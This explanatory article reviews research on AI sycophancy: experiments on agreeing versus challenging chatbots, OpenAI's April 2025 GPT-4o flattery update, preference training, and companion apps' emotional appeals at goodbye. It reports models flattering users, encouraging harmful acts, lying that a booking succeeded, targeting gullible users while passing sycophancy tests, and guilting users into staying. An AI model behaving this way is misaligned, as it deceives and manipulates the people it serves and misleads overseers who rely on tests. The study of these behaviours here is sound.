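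The 48-point gap also leaves out most of the answers, because most took no clear position. The preprint's counts give this fuller picture of the advice requests:

| Answer | People | Average of 11 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicitly endorsed the user's action | 12% | 25% |
| Explicitly declined to endorse it | 19% | 3% |
| Did neither | 69% | 72% |

The models endorsed users about twice as often as people did, but differed from people even more in how rarely they objected. The human responses were popular Reddit comments, which may be harsher than what a friend would say, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much more critical people are than the models in ordinary life.

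These models are also old now. Conlon and Schwardmann (*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 2026) later sent questions about economic choices to 102 other models, including the leading ones of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial preference than against it, but the imbalance had not grown since 2024.

### Hearing "you were right" or "you were wrong"

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute. For example, they imagined they had told relatives about a pregnancy at the home of a sister-in-law who had miscarried three weeks earlier. They read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong.

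In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages. One version of the AI was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was told to treat them as the opposite. Both were told to be polite, respectful and empathic, so their instructions differed on whether to agree with the user but not on tone.

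The table shows the results of the real conversations on 7-point scales.

| Outcome | Agreeing AI compared with disagreeing AI (points) | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 |
| Quality of the AI's answers | +0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +0.43 | 0.23 to 0.62 |
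| Trust in the AI's integrity | +0.45 | 0.22 to 0.68 |
| Wish to use it again for similar questions | +0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 |

The imagined disputes had larger effects on people's judgments. People's sense of being in the right rose by 2.04 points in one experiment and 1.53 in the other, and their willingness to make amends fell by 1.45 and 1.03. Perhaps people are more easily swayed about a stranger's quarrel than about one of their own. Participants wrote letters to the other person, and 75% apologized or admitted fault after a disagreeing reply, compared with 50% after an agreeing one. Nobody checked whether people with real conflicts went on to apologize.

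The agreeing AI may have worked partly by leaving out the other person's point of view. In the real conversations, it suggested considering that point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, while the disagreeing AI did so much more often. For example, the agreeing AI would tell the woman with the heat pump a lot about her right to a warm house but little about her neighbor's sleep.

People didn't seem to notice the slant. In written comments, 7% of those who had talked to the agreeing AI called it objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8% who said this about the disagreeing one. Dan Jurafsky, a computer scientist and co-author, said that users are unaware that sycophancy makes them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic" (Fortune, 2026).

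### Compared with a neutral chatbot

Cheng's experiments compare approval with disapproval, so they can't show how much of the difference came from each. The agreeing AI may have talked people out of apologizing, or the disagreeing AI may have talked them into it. The researchers considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one. For the neutral AI, they had GPT-4o answer without taking a side, then used a second step to remove any leftover validation. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI made participants no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict, and no worse at taking that person's perspective, than a conversation with the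 neutral AI.

They also ran a three-week trial in which 1,364 people talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI about personal problems, or to no AI. People who talked to the sycophantic AI were more certain of their views than those who talked to the challenging one, but not detectably more certain than those who talked to the neutral one. Much of Cheng's effect on certainty may therefore have come from the AI that told people they were wrong, although the neighbor loses an apology under either explanation. The two teams asked different questions, so this result is a reason for doubt rather than a failed replication.

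The evidence is stronger for effects on how people felt about the AI. People who used the sycophantic AI felt more understood than those who used the neutral version, found the conversations more helpful and said they were more likely to act on its advice. They felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, even though the AI kept no memory between conversations. People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale among those who used the sycophantic AI. This group was also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people.

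In another experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. They chose the sycophantic AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, while those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

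This is better evidence on return visits than a rating of willingness, but it still doesn't measure time spent. In the three-week trial, about 84% of people with an AI completed all 12 conversations, with no significant difference between the versions. A $10 bonus for finishing gave them another reason to continue.

Longer use could strengthen these effects. Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University has found that chatbots become more sycophantic the longer someone talks to them, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Ibrahim and colleagues wiped the conversation history after every session, so their trial would have missed any buildup from one session to the next.

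### From agreement to an unwelcome message

Agreeing with people may also earn trust that later helps the AI persuade them of something new. Suppose the woman goes back to the chatbot a week after it took her side, and it tells her that she owes her neighbor an apology after all, or recommends expensive soundproofing from a company that pays for referrals. She might accept either suggestion because the chatbot supported her earlier.

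The experiments show that agreeing with people leads them to trust an AI somewhat more, but the idea that this trust makes them more willing to accept unwelcome messages is mostly an inference. A direct test would have people use either a sycophantic or a neutral AI for several weeks, then have both AIs deliver the same criticism. Ibrahim's trial came close to this design but didn't end with criticism. People were more willing to act on the sycophantic AI's advice, but they probably liked that advice, so this doesn't show how they would have responded to criticism.

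One of Cheng's experiments indirectly tests whether trust makes people more receptive to a reply. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some of the 801 participants that a person had written it and told others that it came from an AI. Participants who thought a person had written the reply rated their trust in the writer's integrity 1.09 points higher and their trust in its ability 0.56 points higher. However, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. The experiment could have missed a difference of up to about half a point, but the result suggests that a large gain in trust doesn't bring a comparable gain in influence.

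Seeming impartial may matter more than seeming trustworthy. In the same experiment, the replies had larger effects on people who thought the source was objective, though this is only a correlation. In Steve Rathje's experiments on political views, people saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Agreement might therefore make a persuader seem impartial, but that impression could disappear once the persuader disagrees.

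Friendliness may protect trust better than agreement does. In the other experiment with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues wrote half the replies in a plain style and half in the style of a close friend. One friendly critical reply began with a greeting, told the reader they had been in the wrong, and ended with a heart. The friendly style made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so it didn't noticeably weaken the criticism.

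In the plain style, agreeing replies scored 0.61 points higher than critical ones for integrity, which is one aspect of trust. In the friendly style, that advantage fell by an estimated 0.63 points, to about zero. A warm critic may therefore be able to keep people's trust without first agreeing with them. The evidence is limited, because the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 0.10 to 1.16 points, and the researchers found no reliable similar change in their other measures.

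Conlon and Schwardmann looked for a "spoonful of sugar" effect, in which support for a user's view makes criticism easier to accept. In their transcripts, opposing arguments and objective facts had no more influence when the AI also offered more supporting arguments. This is the closest anyone has come to a direct test, but the AI's arguments weren't assigned at random. The support and the criticism also came within the same few minutes, and support that builds up over weeks might work differently.

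An ordinary sycophantic chatbot may also be bad at using the trust it earns. Du and colleagues point out that chatbots often give up a position when the user objects. If the woman replied that her neighbor was oversensitive, such a chatbot might withdraw its suggestion that she apologize. To benefit from her trust, a company would have to train or instruct its chatbot to maintain its position on the points that mattered to the company.

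### When sycophantic advice brings people closer together

In Conlon and Schwardmann's main experiment, which had 1,500 participants, advice from a flattering AI moved choices away from people's initial leanings. Each person made ten decisions from a set of 30. In one, they had $3 and could send any amount to a stranger, who would receive double unless the money got lost on the way. They first said whether they were leaning toward sending a little or a lot. Then they either decided immediately or discussed the choice for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one.

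If sycophancy pushed people further in the direction they already favored, the two camps would move further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% expected this to happen.

| | No chatbot | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the AI's arguments that supported the person's leaning | | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the two camps' final choices (standard deviations) | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

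The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by about a fifth, even though it favored the user's side. The more sycophantic one left the gap almost unchanged. Sycophancy therefore did harm compared with a more balanced chatbot, but it left people no further apart than if they had decided alone.

Supporting and opposing arguments in the transcripts were about equally influential, which gives no support to the idea that people learn more from opposing arguments because these are less familiar. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest instead that users expect some bias and correct for it. Someone who expects six in ten arguments to favor him whatever he says has no reason to become more confident when he hears six, but he has a reason to reconsider if he hears only four. Consistent with this, the ordinary chatbot had a larger moderating effect on people who used AI at least once a week. It also made people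 more accurate on questions that had a correct answer.

The correction can fail when a chatbot is more biased than people expect, as the more sycophantic version was. It may also fail when people don't realize that the chatbot is selecting evidence to fit their view. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) studied this with a puzzle in which 557 people had to discover a hidden rule. Someone who guesses that the rule is "even numbers that go up by two" and sees only examples that fit that guess will grow more confident, even if the real rule allows any rising sequence.

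Conlon and Schwardmann also compared three signs of sycophancy: the share of supporting arguments, how much the AI agreed, and how much it flattered. The share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices best, and flattery predicted them least. These are correlations, but Rathje and his colleagues found something similar by experiment. According to PsyPost, their third study, which had 1,183 participants, compared agreeing and disagreeing chatbots that gave facts with ones that only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable.

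People didn't want more sycophancy than the ordinary chatbot already provided. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though that last difference could be due to chance. This is compatible with Ibrahim's finding that most people preferred a sycophantic AI, because the alternatives there were neutral or challenging. People may like some agreement but get little from more of it, particularly when they are trying to earn a bonus by answering correctly.

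Conlon and Schwardmann note that Rathje's team also found that standard chatbots had no effect on political attitudes. But they accept that sycophancy could do more harm where people's identities are at stake, and most of the decisions they studied involved little pride. The AI in their study also had something to contribute, because it could explain a tax schedule or the odds of a lottery equally well to people on either side. In a quarrel between neighbors over a heat pump, a chatbot has only the user's account of how loud the pump is.

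## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In most of the experiments on personal disputes, researchers had to tell a chatbot to take the user's side. In April 2025 OpenAI accidentally produced a similar chatbot and released it to ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users. The model was GPT-4o, which many of the experiments described so far also used. OpenAI published a short explanation of what had gone wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29, and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2.

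### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday its staff could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that ChatGPT called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

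These are anecdotes, and OpenAI didn't publish how often such replies occurred. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, a critical commentary on OpenAI's second account, cites earlier reports of ChatGPT reinforcing people's delusions and argues that the update made an existing pattern much worse.

### Why OpenAI released it

The update combined several changes meant to help the model better use feedback, memory and recent data. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers like those ChatGPT users had given a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

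The update generally did well in automated tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery, and none of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

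OpenAI attributed the misleading results to relying too much on short-term feedback, which doesn't capture how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Bystanders may also have noticed the insincerity more easily than the people being flattered, as in Jones's research. People in the A/B test saw only the compliments meant for them, but after the release they could compare screenshots and see that ChatGPT flattered everyone. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the people who complained may not have been the ones who had liked the update.

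### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So many users protested that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. It also made GPT-5 friendlier with small touches such as "Good question", and said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and acknowledged that some of them preferred its conversational style and warmth. ChatGPT has so many users that 0.1% could still be several hundred thousand people.

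Some users were still campaigning for GPT-4o eight months after OpenAI withdrew it. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes their movement, Keep4o. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, held an online question session, supporters filled it with requests to bring the model back. One supporter, who praised GPT-4o for keeping up with his jokes and tone, proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that it would survive without the company. Software developers could still reach some versions of the model, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access will end in January 2027.

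The protests are good evidence that a chatbot's manner can make some people very reluctant to give it up, but much weaker evidence that flattery was the reason. The campaigners weren't asking for the April update back, which had lasted only a few days, and they also complained that newer models seemed less intelligent. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports similar distress over a different model in November 2026, so some of the grief may come from losing any familiar chatbot.

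### How a slight preference becomes a habit

No one at OpenAI set out to build a flatterer. The likely cause is preference training, which most chatbots go through and which works roughly as follows:

1. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer, or click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer.
2. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It gives any new answer a score.
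3. The chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to write answers like those with high scores.

In an invented example, raters compare pairs of equally good answers, only one of which agrees with the user, and they choose the agreeable one 55% of the time. The reward model therefore scores agreeable answers slightly higher. The chatbot at first writes both kinds equally often, and each round of training multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by 55/45, or about 1.22.

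| Rounds of training | Share of answers that are agreeable |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

Raters chose the agreeable answer 55% of the time, but the chatbot ends up giving it almost every time. The agreeable answer always gets the higher score, so further training keeps making the chatbot more likely to give it.

Developers usually limit this by penalizing the chatbot for drifting too far from its starting point. Other qualities also compete with agreeableness. Suppose a user is wrong, so no answer can be both accurate and agreeable, and the reward model gives 0.40 points for accuracy and 0.20 for agreement. The accurate answer scores higher, so training teaches the chatbot to correct people. Now suppose developers make two changes that each add 0.15 to the reward for agreement. With either change alone, agreement earns 0.35 and the accurate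 answer still scores higher. With both, agreement earns 0.50, and the same training teaches the chatbot to agree with people who are wrong.

This would explain how several changes that each looked harmless could produce a model that flattered users when OpenAI combined them. The company hasn't published the actual weights, so the explanation is a plausible guess.

### What raters prefer

Early evidence that preference training encourages sycophancy came from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. They often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem, even though they could name the right poet when asked. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions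 when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

Sharma and colleagues then looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and calculated how well each feature predicted people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, although people also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so the 55% in the invented example is realistic.

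Another of their tests used 266 common misconceptions. Anthropic's reward model scored a well-written answer that endorsed the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the model usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the flattering answer higher 45% of the time.

Optimizing Claude 2's answers for the reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy but not others. Sharma and colleagues also found that the model was sycophantic before this stage of training, so it must have acquired some of this tendency earlier, perhaps from the human writing it had learned from.

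A later study from Meta gives more reason to doubt that raters simply like flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human ratings, including the one Sharma's team had used. They separated appropriate agreement from agreement with claims that called for correction. In many comparisons, both answers were equally agreeable. In the rest, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in two of the collections and 52% in the third, whose raters came from five countries.

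The preference for agreeable answers was often strongest where the user was right. Where the user made an invalid moral claim, the collections differed. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare models, the more agreeable answer was much more likely to win (by 23 percentage points). In the five-country collection, it was slightly less likely to win (by 2 points). How a company recruits and instructs its raters may therefore matter as much as human nature.

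Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their data weaken the claim that human ratings teach models to flatter. That is a fair reading of the ratings, but training can amplify a weak preference, and a model rewarded for agreeing with people who are right may learn to agree with everyone. The researchers didn't train a model on these ratings, so they couldn't check for either effect.

They did train one on ratings from an AI judge. Many developers now use such judges alongside human raters. The judge followed grading rules based on values such as supportiveness and empathy. Claude wrote the rules without mentioning sycophancy, but the supportiveness rule rewarded answers that "validate their views". After 1,000 training steps, models whose judge favored these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for models whose judge favored the opposite values. After 10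 steps, the gap was 0.3 percentage points.

So amplification happens, but in this experiment it was much weaker than in the invented example. The researchers had also picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, whereas randomly selected values sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced it.

### Flattering only the people it works on

Training can also teach a chatbot to flatter selectively, as human flatterers do. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn thumbs-up ratings from users simulated by other AI models.

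At first, every simulated user gave "gameable" feedback, meaning that harmful behavior could win their approval. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and to agree with political opinions, however extreme. When a ticket booking failed, the model told the user that it had succeeded.

Not all real users are gameable, so Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in therapy-style conversations gameable. The model learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. In one pair of nearly identical conversations, changing the description of the user changed the model's reply. The researchers say the result also holds when the descriptions don't reveal which users are gullible.

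A simple example shows why training would produce this. Suppose that 98 of 100 users approve only of honest advice and two approve only of encouragement. A model that is honest with everyone earns 98 approvals, and one that flatters everyone earns two. A model that tells the two groups apart and gives each the response it approves of earns all 100. Because that is the highest score, training can teach a model to look for vulnerable people without anyone instructing it to.

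This goes beyond the habit of agreeing, toward instrumental sycophancy, because the model's flattery depended on whether it would work on a particular person. Some of its behavior was also persuasion. When the researchers filtered out conversations in which the model lied about bookings, it learned to talk people out of their trips instead, which left them with no missing ticket to complain about. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

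Existing tests for sycophancy did not detect the problem. The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same on them as it had before training. Adding examples of safe behavior to the training did little to reduce the harm but improved the scores, which could mislead a developer into thinking the model was safer.

The users were simulated, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such behavior or how easily a chatbot could identify them. Williams and colleagues accept that some of their scenarios were unrealistic. But their main result requires only that a small minority rate harmful flattery highly, which is easy to believe after the GPT-4o episode.

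Commercial chatbots already respond to who the user seems to be, though there is no evidence that they pick out vulnerable people in this way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user, then a message from that user designed to invite unwarranted agreement. Adding the profile increased unwarranted agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone other than the user made little difference.

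Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to it. OpenAI had already found in April 2025 that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse.

### Whether warmth makes a chatbot less accurate

If warmth and flattery were separate, a developer could remove the flattery and leave the warmth. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), two of whom helped run the three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots, tested whether they are separate in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies to sound warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the results and asked them factual and medical questions.

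The warm models made more mistakes than the originals, and the gap grew when the question included a sign of sadness or a mistaken belief.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (pp) |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but on plain questions the average increase was below 9 points on each of the four tests. Even so, an extra 7.4 points is a lot for a change of style. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard mathematics tests, and all but one did about as well on general knowledge, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem.

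The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models were about as accurate as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth, not the extra training, reduced accuracy. Simply instructing a model to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three small models on a larger set of conversations from the same source, once with the replies rewritten to be warm and once with the original replies. Training on the original replies did at least as much damage as training on the warm ones. For example, both lowered one Llama model's score on a test of common falsehoods from 74% to 65%. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to a mismatch between the casual conversations used in training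 and the factual questions in the tests.

This is hard to reconcile with the cold models, which trained on conversations from the same source without becoming less accurate. One possible explanation is that the original replies, which came from an early version of ChatGPT, were worse than GPT-4o's warm and cold rewrites. The two teams also used different amounts of training data, and Shi's models were all small.

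Some of Shi's own results suggest that warmth does do some harm. Another experiment used training examples that matched the tests, and compared models trained to be warm everywhere with models trained to suit their tone to each task, such as directness for mathematics and warmth for emotional support. Most of the damage disappeared in both versions. But on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the uniformly warm version of all three models did worse than the version with a varied tone, and 9 to 23 points worse than the original. The varied tone made one model less sycophantic, but that model still gave the sycophantic answer about 90% of the time.

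The link between kindness and agreement also depends on the model. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had 13 small models play characters who were more or less agreeable. Nine of the models gave more sycophantic answers when playing more agreeable characters.

A developer can therefore probably make a chatbot warm without making it much less accurate, but not by adding warmth to every answer and failing to check the facts. The danger seems greatest with users who are both upset and mistaken, who are also the most likely to find a warm manner appealing.

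### Rules and tests since 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic both now tell their models in writing not to flatter. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for how ChatGPT should behave, allows the chatbot to sympathize with a user's reasons for holding a view but not to change its own position just to agree. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids flattery, sycophancy, and trying to keep people engaged or dependent for its own sake. Claude should deliver the truth tactfully, but not at the expense of honesty.

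The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but that didn't prevent the April update. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to hold back a model whose behavior seems wrong even if users like it. The GPT-5 system card, the safety report released with the model in August 2025, reports sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. Anthropic used automated conversations to check Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, for faults including sycophancy and encouraging users' delusions.

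Outside comparisons show that models still differ widely. In Bhattacharjee's test of 14 models, the share of messages that drew inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48% before any profile was added. But an average can hide the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found. If a chatbot flatters only 2% of users, it will score well on a test that doesn't imitate those users.

Developers can also overcorrect. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training a model to resist its users may stop it from changing its mind when it should. If the woman with the heat pump correctly tells a chatbot that it quoted the noise level of the wrong pump, it should accept the correction. Counting how often chatbots agree with users is therefore not enough to test for sycophancy, because a chatbot that always disagreed would get the best score.

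## Companion apps and romance scams

The makers of companion apps, such as Replika and Character.ai, sell affection on purpose, whereas OpenAI released a flattering chatbot by mistake. The apps' chatbots act as friends, partners or confidants. Most of the companies earn money from subscriptions, extra purchases or advertising, so they benefit when people stay longer. Romance scammers also offer closeness, but they do it to get the target's savings. Researchers who study the apps examine whether a chatbot can use closeness to keep people talking longer, while those who study the scams examine whether it can use closeness to get people to comply with requests.

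### Who has an AI companion

Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). People who use AI this way don't necessarily feel close to it. In most countries, people were more likely to rate the relationship as medium quality than as high or low. Among people with AI friends, almost half of Australians rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of Poles.

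Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports a similar share from a survey that the Christian youth organization Young Life ran in 11 countries. Most of those with a companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. This comparison is easy to meet, because most people have a relative they tell very little.

In the Gallup survey, people who used AI as a friend were lonelier. Gallup's researchers say their data can't show whether lonely people turn to AI, AI makes people lonelier, or something else causes both. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so few could have been relying on AI alone for friendship.

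In a 2025 trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 981 people used ChatGPT over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a text version, a version with a neutral voice or one with a more engaging voice, so the trial can test the effects of these versions better than a survey could. People who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers didn't control how much each person used it, so this link has the same three possible explanations as Gallup's.

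Comparing the versions is a better way to judge the effect of an engaging manner. At first, both the engaging voice and the neutral voice seemed to leave people less lonely and dependent than text did. The advantage shrank among heavy users, especially those with the neutral voice. If an engaging manner were the main cause of dependence, the engaging voice would probably have done worse than the neutral one.

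### What the apps write when people leave

Some people tell a companion chatbot that they are leaving, which gives it a chance to reply. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) searched three collections of chatbot conversations for phrases such as "goodbye" and "gtg" ("got to go") and found them in 12% to 23% of conversations. The share was higher in longer conversations and exceeded half in some of the longest.

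The researchers then tested six popular apps. For each app, they ran 200 conversations in which GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a chatbot and said goodbye. Two of the researchers read the chatbots' final replies and marked those that used an emotional appeal to keep the user chatting.

Such appeals appeared in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's, an average of 37.4% across these five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none, which brings the average for all six to 31%. Flourish is a wellness app made by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as a commercial one.

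In about a third of the appeals, the chatbot suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In others, it implied that it would suffer, pressed the user for an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss by leaving. In 13%, it wrote as though the user couldn't leave without its permission.

If 12% to 23% of conversations include a goodbye and 37.4% of goodbyes get an emotional appeal, then 4% to 9% of conversations contain one. Someone who chats once a day would see such an appeal about one to three times a month. These estimates are rough because the goodbye and appeal rates come from different apps, and the appeal rate comes from simulated users.

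De Freitas and colleagues don't know why the chatbots do this. Developers might have instructed them to, or training for engagement might have produced the habit unintentionally. Another possible reason on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai is that the researchers talked to popular characters there, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend may object to a goodbye because that fits the role.

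### Another minute and a half

To test whether the appeals work, the researchers had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. Everyone then sent a prewritten goodbye, Jessie gave one of six replies, and people could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. They didn't know that the researchers would pay them for the extra time, so staying seemed to mean giving up their own time, which people rarely have to do in persuasion experiments.

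Another 1,137 people read a goodbye and one of the replies instead of chatting with Jessie, then rated how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterward (seconds) | Messages sent afterward | Wish to quit the app (0 to 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
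| Complains that it got no answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Asks whether the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to go | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five appeals kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. According to the paper's abstract, they increased engagement "by up to 14×", but that figure refers to the number of messages, and it is large because people sent almost none after a neutral goodbye. The most effective reply kept people for an extra 82 seconds, about 9% of the length of the conversation they had just had.

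The researchers also told everyone when to say goodbye. Someone who has decided to go to bed may be harder to keep in a conversation than someone whose 15 minutes are up, so the effect could be smaller in ordinary use. It could also be larger, because the participants had no history with Jessie and had other paid studies to get to.

Delaying users' goodbyes increases a company's total use only if the extra time from users who stay exceeds the time lost from users it drives away. Suppose users chat once a day for 15 minutes and always say goodbye. Begging them to stay adds about 26 seconds to each chat, or 2.9%, so it would reduce total use if it drove away more than about 2.8% of users. Promising one more thing adds 9.1%, so it would increase total use unless it drove away more than about 8.3%.

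The ratings suggest that the promise is worth using for an app but begging is not. Begging raised the wish to quit by 24 points, and the promise didn't raise it at all. But the neutral goodbye in this experiment was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", while people who chatted with Jessie had received a kind one. The curt goodbye may also have put people off, which would make the promise look more harmless than it is.

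De Freitas and colleagues found that people rated all five appeals, including the promise, as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye. People apparently recognized the promise as a trick and didn't mind it very much. These ratings don't quite support the researchers' worry that such a tactic could escape notice.

### Why people stayed

In a further experiment, 1,160 people got either the neutral goodbye or the promise of one more thing. Those who got the promise were more curious (about 68 out of 100, compared with 51), but both groups expected about the same enjoyment from continuing (about 57), so enjoyment doesn't explain why people stayed.

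Closeness to Jessie didn't explain why they stayed, either. Half of them had chatted for 5 minutes beforehand and half for 15, and the promise worked equally well on both groups. But 15 minutes is little time to build a friendship, and the researchers accept that months of intimacy might strengthen the tactics that rely on guilt.

Curiosity is a better explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first appears. In the researchers' statistical analysis, curiosity accounts for only six or seven extra seconds, while the same promise had kept people for an extra 82 seconds in the first experiment. The questionnaire may have measured curiosity badly, or people may have replied because it is odd not to reply to someone who says there is one more thing.

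The transcripts also suggest that some people replied out of politeness. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written back after an appeal to stay. About 43% of the people were polite, 31% were curious and 15% reacted badly, and three quarters repeated that they were leaving. Even when the chatbot had "grabbed" the person's arm, more than 40% were polite. One person offered to come back, "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

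Angrier people sent more messages and wrote more words, apparently to tell the chatbot off, but they did not stay any longer before leaving.

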